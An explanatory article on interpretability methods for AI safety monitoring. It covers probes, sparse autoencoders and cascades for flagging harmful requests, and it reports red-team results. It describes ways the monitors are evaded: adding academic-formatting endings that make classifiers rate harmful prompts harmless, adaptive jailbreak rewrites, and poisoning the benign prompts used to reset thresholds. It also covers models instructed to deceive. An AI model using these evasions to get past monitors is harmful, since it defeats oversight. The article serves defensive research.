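# Interpretability tools for content moderation, compliance explanations, and detecting deception and sycophancy in language models

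## What interpretability tools read inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Interpretability research tries to work this out. Its tools measure, and sometimes alter, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output.

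Companies that run chatbots want to use interpretability tools to catch harmful requests and answers. Regulators and people affected by automated decisions want to know why a system decided as it did. Safety researchers want to detect deception, where a model states or implies something that its internal state or reasoning indicates it takes to be false. They also look for sycophancy, where a model agrees with or praises a user despite the evidence or its own better answer.

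### From a prompt to activations

The prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question with an alarming verb. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In a mid-sized model, each list has several thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

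Each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that the list at "process" can take in something from "kill" and from "Python". A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

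h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the embedding and the other terms are what the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation, and most of the tools below take activations as their input.

After the last layer, the model turns the activation at the final position into logits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as unnormalised probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer from a 40-layer model produces 12,000 residual-stream activations, not counting those for the prompt.

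A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so one number in the list usually doesn't stand for a single concept such as violence or software. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in an activation. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that fits some concepts well but has documented counterexamples.

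### The tools, with small worked cases

The sums below use activations of two or three numbers in place of several thousand. The arithmetic is otherwise the same.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label, such as harmful or harmless. The usual kind is linear:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training has produced w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, and a prompt gives x = (2, −1, 0.5). Multiplying w and x entry by entry and summing gives 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding b gives 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73% chance of harm. The probe doesn't change the language model, and it adds very little computation because the model already computes x.

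A difference-of-means direction is even simpler to compute. If the average activation is (3, 1, 0) over harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) over harmless ones, the direction is the first minus the second, (2, 0, −2). Multiplying the activation x from above by this direction gives 3. Multiplying the midpoint of the two averages by it gives 2, so x falls on the harmful side. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the method to refusals. For each example, it averages the activations over either the formatting tokens after the user's message or all of the model's written reasoning. It then averages the refused and non-refused examples separately, subtracts one average from the other, and repeats this at layers from early to late. The choice of tokens matters because the two sets come from different stages of the model's processing.

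Steering uses a direction to change an activation rather than measure it. The experimenter adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, then runs the remaining layers on the result. Subtracting half of (2, 0, −2) from x gives (1, −1, 1.5), whose score along the direction falls from 3 to −1. If a model that was about to refuse now complies, the direction had some influence on refusing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists precise control without retraining among the strengths of steering, and unclear generalisation among its limits. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

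Probes and difference-of-means directions both need labelled examples of a concept that somebody already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units from a large learned set, and researchers call each unit a feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, z lists how active each feature is, and λ sets the price of activity. The first term punishes a poor reconstruction, and the second punishes using many features or using them strongly. Suppose the learned set contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation is (3.1, 4.0), and λ is 0.1. The first two features together can rebuild the activation exactly, at activities 3.1 and 4.0, for a total cost of 0.71. The third feature alone, at activity 5, gives (3, 4). That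 leaves an error of 0.01, but the total cost is only 0.51, so training favours the single feature.

People or another language model label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. The label is a hypothesis, and researchers dispute whether features have single meanings. An SAE's reconstruction of the activations also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's original activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

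A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, researchers claim, produces a particular behaviour. In the standard example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, and the model tends to continue with "Sally". In a small two-layer transformer, two attention heads are enough to do this. The first head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Sally" records that "Aunt" came just before. At the second "Aunt", the other head uses that record to find "Sally" and raise its score as the next token. The same principle applies in larger models, but the details are more complicated.

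Researchers find circuits largely by activation patching, replacing one component's activation with its value from another run. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If patching a component from the Italy run into the France run shifts the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about the country. This test doesn't detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

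### What each kind of evidence supports

These tools support claims of different strength, and much confusion in the field comes from treating a weaker claim as a stronger one. The weakest claim is that information is present in the model's activations. A probe that does well on new examples shows that a classifier can predict the label from those activations. It does not show that the model uses the information, because the probe is a separate program added afterwards. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls this a main limitation of the method. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes correlational probes, which test whether information is present, from causal probes, which test whether the model uses it.

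A probe can even be wrong about whether a representation contains a property. If it is powerful enough, it can memorise its training examples and appear to find a pattern that isn't there. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check for this, which is to train the same probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called selectivity, and low selectivity suggests that the probe may be memorising. A probe can also detect a correlated property instead of the one under study. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) used synthetic text to test probes on representations that did not contain the concept at all. Accuracy was about 50%, as expected, when the concept was unrelated to the model's main task, but it rose as the two became more correlated. Similarly,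 a harm probe whose harmful training examples all mention weapons may learn to detect mentions of weapons instead of harm.

Testing the stronger claim that the model uses the information requires intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues distinguish two tests, necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour when researchers disable everything else. They report that, in practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

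In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show that the information a probe reads from a model can differ greatly from the information the model uses to answer. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They took a truth probe from earlier work and used an SAE to split the model's layer-20 activations into 16,384 features. Then they ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each one aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing a matched set that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped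 1%.

The team chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so their larger effect is not very surprising. The 6% is more informative, because the features behind it shifted the probe's own score far more than the shared ones did. On held-out statements the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, and these results come from one small preprint on one model and one task. Removing the features also changed the model's output without making the model honest. Of 90 flips in a set of 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the answers became no more accurate.

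An explanation must also be understandable to its audience and complete enough for its purpose. Barez and colleagues propose measuring understanding by how much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it, and completeness by how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and gains little from learning which pixels were active. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can seem complete because it matches a model's average performance on a task, yet explain individual decisions poorly.

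A moderation filter can rely on a correlation, provided that the correlation survives distribution shift, the difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. It is hard to tell a feature that only responds to deception in a story from one that helps make the model deceive, but Sharkey and colleagues argue that a detector that flags both can still help catch deception by the model. A correlation is not enough to explain a loan refusal, because it does not tell the applicant why they were refused.

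### What counts as a right answer

A detector's output also has to be checked against a correct answer, and the three uses differ a good deal in how that answer is determined. For harmful content, people label examples under a policy. They disagree about borderline cases, but anyone can inspect a label and dispute it. For compliance, the correct verdict depends on applying a written rule to the facts of the case, so it can change when the rule changes, even if the text under review stays the same.

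Deception has no direct label. Outsiders can check whether a statement is false, but they have no independent way to tell whether the model took it to be false. Researchers therefore instruct a model to lie, or they build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. A detector that works in these cases may not work on deception that nobody instructed or trained the model to produce. Sycophancy is easier to label than deception, because an experimenter can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and compare the answers.

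### Rivals that use no internals

Each of these jobs also has simpler methods that use only text. A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that assesses a text according to written instructions. Other monitors check the reasoning that many models write before answering. Sharkey and colleagues note that this reasoning does not directly use a model's internals and is not entirely faithful to the process behind the decision.

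The text-only methods work on any model whose output one can see. Most interpretability methods need access to weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues point out, and outsiders seldom have that access for proprietary models. A probe is therefore worth using only if it uses less compute than a guard model or catches something the text does not show.

### Scoring a detector

Comparisons of detectors often report recall and the false positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful or deceptive cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or honest cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag, and lowering the threshold increases both.

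AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It doesn't require choosing a threshold. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

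When harmful cases are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and runs a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags 95 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

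Even with 100% recall, only about 9% of flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to nearly half. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, the original detector would raise 950 correct flags and one false flag, so a balanced benchmark is almost no guide to the share of flags that will be wrong in use.

The harm from the thousand false flags depends on what the service does with a flagged request. If it blocks the request, a thousand people with innocent questions get no answer. If it sends the request to a slower, more accurate classifier, which engineers call a cascade, it has to run that classifier on about 0.1% of its traffic.

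## Probes that flag harmful requests and answers in deployed models

A probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses activations that the chatbot has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using two of Google's open Gemma 3 models. By their figures, the larger model has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A linear probe on all its layers needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model the size of the smaller one, with four billion parameters, needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many.

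In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced its first Constitutional Classifiers. These were separate language models trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The company reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%, which gave Anthropic a practical reason to look for savings.

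In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes on requests for information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier. A probe that used a moving average performed between two classifiers that needed about 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The probe itself needed about 0.1%, by the team's illustrative figures. The test data included attempts by red-teamers, who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, but they had been attacking other classifiers, so the results did not show how well the probes would withstand direct attack.

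### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026 checks answers as well as requests. It scores an exchange, meaning the user's messages together with the answer so far, and updates the score at every new token, so that it can stop an answer midway. The probe joins the activations from all layers at that token into one long list, ψ_t, and computes

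z_t = w·ψ_t + b

This is the linear probe from the previous section without the sigmoid. Researchers call the raw score z_t a logit, and a higher logit means a higher estimated chance of harm.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. More attacks succeeded when probes used fewer layers.

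The training labels create a difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, before the exchange is complete. The team made two changes to the usual training method. The first was to average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one stray token scores 8 and its fifteen neighbours score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is still on the harmless side. A harmful passage should raise the score over many tokens in a row.

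The second change deals with harmless beginnings. Suppose two conversations open with the same page of ordinary chemistry, and only one of them goes on to something dangerous. One has the label "harmful" and the other "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore minimised a weighted loss,

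loss = Σ a_t · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), with a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

Here y is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The weights a_t sum to 1 and are largest on the tokens where the probe's estimate of harm is highest. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate on those tokens.

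Suppose an exchange has only three scored positions, whose averaged logits are −3, −2 and 4. If the exchange is harmful, the plain average of the three penalties is 1.73, nearly all of it from the first two positions, where the probe correctly treated the opening as harmless. The weighted loss is only 0.03, because 99.7% of the weight falls on the last position. If the exchange is harmless and the 4 is a false alarm, the plain average is 1.40 but the weighted loss is 4.0. This heavy penalty for false alarms suits a filter that runs while the model writes, because a single confident false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. Each change reduced the attack success rate when the team applied it alone, and the two together reduced it the most.

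In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average:

m_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·m_{t−1}

where α sets how much the newest token counts. The software then has to store one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. The team did not train the probe with this average, because the window had worked well and was easy to implement.

### Sending suspicious exchanges to a second classifier

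A high probe score does not stop an answer by itself. It sends the exchange to a second classifier, a language model that the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and that works on the text. For these exchanges, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. A strongly negative score from the classifier can therefore cancel a moderately positive score from the probe, and vice versa.

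Keeping the probe in the final score helps because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The team chose the weights in this comparison on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, an error that the second classifier can correct.

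From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two figures should be close if harmful requests are as rare as in the previous section's example.

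Their paper compares four systems. The table shows how much compute each one uses relative to the team's version of the first Constitutional Classifiers, which the team sets at 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
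| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The probe cascade needs about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, but the probe is not responsible for all of that saving. A newer second-stage model and better engineering had already cut the cost of a text classifier about threefold, which leaves a factor of roughly 14. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give a formula that explains most of the rest:

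total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total, because a language model had to process every exchange. With a probe, the first term almost disappears, and the total is little more than 5.5% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

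How much the probe cascade reduces refusals depends on the baseline. The company advertises an 87% reduction from the original system's 0.38% refusal rate. But a later version of that system had a rate of only 0.073%, and the probe cascade refused slightly more often than the two text-only systems that assessed whole exchanges.

Paid red-teamers tried to find a single attack strategy that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe cascade and found one such strategy, which did not work on all eight questions.

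One success in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate of the four, but the counts are small. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so a count of one could easily be due to chance. The team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the earlier campaigns and these two. The figures support the claim that the probe let the system run with far less computation and no obvious loss of protection, but they do not establish that it made the system harder to break. Expert red-teamers outside the paid programme did find strategies that worked on all the questions against the cascade of two text classifiers, although they needed automated tools and much effort.

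### Why long prompts defeat some probes

In the same month, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) described probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes check only what users send, for requests that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Such requests are hard to identify because a security engineer testing a company's own software may ask nearly the same question as an attacker.

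The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including code prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and had a harmful request somewhere inside. Training on such long prompts takes a lot of compute, so the team wanted a probe that would work on them without that training. Whether a probe did so depended mostly on pooling, the step that combines information from all the tokens into one score for the prompt.

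The simplest method takes the mean. For a prompt of n tokens with activations x_1 to x_n, the score is

f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

This probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts. Suppose 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are harmful and score 10, while the rest score −1. The mean score is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

An attention probe weights the tokens instead of treating them equally. A small neural network first turns each activation x_j into a new list of numbers, y_j. Several heads, each with two learned lists q_h and v_h, then compute

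f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) (v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

The list q_h determines how much a token counts, and v_h determines its score. When the team trained this probe only on short prompts, it still missed 87.88% of the attacks in long ones. Each head takes a weighted average of the token scores, so the other tokens in a very long prompt can outweigh even a token with a large weight. If one token has weight exp(8), or about 2,981, and 900,000 others have weight 1, that token has only about 0.3% of the total weight.

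The team's MultiMax design takes each head's highest-scoring token and ignores the others:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Harmless text can no longer dilute a high score, but it can produce one by accident, and each additional token makes that more likely. A version with 20 heads caught all the attacks in long prompts but also flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts.

The probe that the team selected for further work is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages. For one head, with a_j as the attention weight of token j and v_j as its score, the calculation is

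v̄_t = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, summed over j = t − 9 to t

f = max_t v̄_t

This probe weighs a harmful passage only against the text immediately around it, and one stray token usually affects the result less than it would if the probe simply took the highest token score. The probe missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.23% of ordinary prompts.

The team also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.34% of the attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. An automated search program, AlphaEvolve, tried about 2,500 designs and found variants of MultiMax on its own. The best of them performed about as well as the selected probe.

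### Probes against a language model as judge

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with language models instructed to classify the same prompts. The table shows three of the probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower figures are better throughout.

| Measure | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
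| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Adaptive attacks missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
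| Weighted test error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The last row combines all the tests. It counts a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a lower weighted error than the selected probe, with Pro at 2.21%. According to the paper's text, another of the team's probes outperformed all the language models, but that probe's reported error was 2.50%, higher than Pro's. The probes did beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.71%, and the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. In many of these comparisons, the error bars are wide and overlap.

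The selected probe and Flash differ more in individual rows than in their totals. The probe was better at recognising harmless security questions and catching known jailbreaks, but much worse when an attack developed over several turns of conversation. These differences make it useful to combine the two. Google's cascade does this with two thresholds, whereas Anthropic's probe has one. The system allows prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector achieved alone. The team also reports that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

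Neither the probe nor the language models did well on the adaptive tests, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten harmful requests to get past safeguards. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, Flash 20.65% and Pro 33.87%. A cascade does not fully solve this problem, because a prompt that gets a very low score from the probe never reaches the language model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already warned that an attacker might need to defeat only the weaker first stage.

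Google's 42.46% is not comparable with Anthropic's single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Google's figure is the share of individual prompts that one detector missed. Anthropic counted only strategies that worked on most of a set of questions and defeated both the model's own safety training and the classifiers.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in versions of Gemini available to users. The error rates above come from curated test sets, not from that deployment. Smaller companies have begun to sell similar monitoring. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, says customers can use its platform to monitor models in production, including with monitors that run during inference. The company's description of its product does not show how well these monitors work.

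### Results on open models

Researchers outside the large laboratories can run the same kind of test on models with public weights. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect any interaction that could lead to significant harm, including legitimate requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations from GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets from other sources.

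The best pooling methods were a plain mean and two kinds of weighted average. Methods that took a maximum did worse on most of the datasets, the reverse of what Google found on long prompts. No pooling method is best for every filter, probably because filters detect different things. Whether a medical conversation is high-stakes can depend on the whole conversation, while a request for help with a cyberattack may take up one sentence in a million tokens.

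At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model detector caught 55%, but the probe used about a millionth of the compute. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that a probe can be a good first filter. Their cascade sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to a language model and averaged the two scores. For a given amount of compute, it outperformed either method alone. However, half the test cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell among the uncertain cases. If only one request in ten thousand were harmful, the median request would be clearly harmless, and a service would need a different rule for choosing which requests to escalate.

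*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) compares a probe with established guard models. The probe is a six-layer network of 12.6 million parameters, trained on final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). On the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, the probe scored 83.5, ahead of WildGuard (81.9) and LlamaGuard3 (77.3). On BeaverTails, it scored 82.7, behind WildGuard (84.4) and BeaverDam (89.9).

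These results suggest that a small probe can match guard models with several hundred times as many parameters, but the comparison favours the probe. Khatri and colleagues trained it on examples from each dataset before testing it there, and they took the guard models' scores from other papers. The probe's strongest result, an F1 of 99.1 on a third dataset, WildJailbreak, covers only the plain prompts, not the adversarial ones. The team did not test how well the probe resists attacks. The lead author works for a company, Wrynx.

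Performance can also fall when the harmless prompts change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained on XSTest, a dataset in which harmless and harmful prompts share alarming words. On XSTest, probes on four open models reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the prompts' words. On OR-Bench, which other researchers built with a different method, the probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the word-based classifier. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful.

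Better training data can remove some of these false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in material an AI system reads. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", conversations that match an attacked one but contain no injection. Adding clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut this figure to 17%. The improvement was smaller in applications that were not in the training data, where false alarms on clean twins fell from 57% to 22%. In those applications, the probe also caught fewer plain-text attacks at its default threshold, down from 95% to 58%.

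### When the model changes underneath the probe

A company can keep a text-based guard model when it updates its chatbot, but a probe depends on the chatbot's activations, which the update changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured what happens if the company keeps the old probe and threshold. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then measured the rate again on the updated model, in 18 comparisons across 16 public updates.

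The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the contrast has no single explanation. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In a cascade, that would send about fifteen times as much harmless traffic to the more compute-intensive second stage. If the probe could refuse requests by itself, it would refuse about one in seven harmless requests.

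AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful prompts still rank above benign ones and the AUROC stays the same, but many more benign prompts cross a fixed threshold. A company that checked only AUROC would miss these extra false positives.

The company can make the repair without new labels by running a stored set of benign prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold to the score that only 1% of them reach. This brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine of the first comparisons. The stored prompts must be trustworthy, because the highest-scoring ones alone determine the new threshold. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of a set of 1,000 with harmful prompts chosen to score highly, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

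## Sparse features as moderation classifiers and as reasons for a flag

Even a probe with a well-chosen threshold gives a moderator only a score. Breaking that score into its parts would not explain it, because individual values in an activation seldom correspond to recognisable concepts. With a classifier built on the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a moderator can see which features raised or lowered the score.

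### From features to a list of reasons

The software runs the prompt through the language model and uses the SAE to encode the activation at every token. It then pools the results, for example by taking each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt:

F_i = max_t z_{t,i}

where z_{t,i} is the activity of feature i at token t. Researchers fit a linear model to the pooled values,

score = sigmoid(Σ w_i F_i + b)

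and choose the weights that minimise

cross-entropy + λ Σ |w_i|

The second term sets most weights to exactly zero, so the classifier depends on relatively few features. Feature i contributes w_i F_i to the sum, and the software can print the largest contributions beside the features' labels.

Suppose a user asks how a dangerous virus spreads through the air and wants 2,000 words with headings in italics. Suppose also that three features have non-zero contributions and b is −1.

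| Feature label | Highest activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | 2.0 | 1.5 | +3.0 |
| Releasing something into the air | 1.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Academic research | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

The sum is 1.6, which the sigmoid converts to an 83% estimated probability of harm, so the system flags the request. A moderator who reads the list sees two reasons for concern and one mitigating fact, that the user seems to be a researcher, and may well let the request through.

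The third label could be wrong. The feature could instead be active on formatting instructions, such as word counts and italics, and have a negative weight only because the harmless training prompts happened to contain more of them. In that case, the request contains no evidence of a legitimate purpose, and anyone could lower a harmful question's score by adding a word count. The classifier computes the same score under either label, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

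Even correct labels account only for the classifier's score, not for the chatbot's own decision whether to refuse.

### How feature classifiers compare with plain probes

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic on prompts about biological weapons. The researchers trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either SAE features or raw activations from a middle layer of two models: a small 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had an SAE with a million features. With maximum pooling, the features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic test sets, or slightly better, but raw activations did slightly better on the one human dataset.

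The clearest gain from using features came on a test set that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewritten in encodings such as base64. The feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier.

When the team inspected the features with large weights, they found one that counted strongly towards "harmless" and was active on instructions for formatting academic papers. They wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the feature classifier and the plain probe rated almost all of the 900 results harmless. The team also tried to find such an attack without features, by looking at the prompts that most strongly activated the raw numbers with the largest weights. That search produced phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which left most harmful prompts classified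 as harmful.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested features on several tasks, including the detection of toxic text in five languages. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with SAEs that Google had already trained. For each text, they summed each feature's activity over all tokens, then recorded a 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and a 0 otherwise. This keeps the reasons for a flag simple, because each feature is either present or absent. On toxicity, the features achieved an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the model's raw activations.

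That margin of about five points probably overstates the features' advantage, because the raw-activation probe used only the last token of each text while the features came from all the tokens. The choice of pooling alone can change a probe's results a great deal. In other languages, the classifiers that Gallifant and colleagues trained on English had F1 scores 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained on the language being tested.

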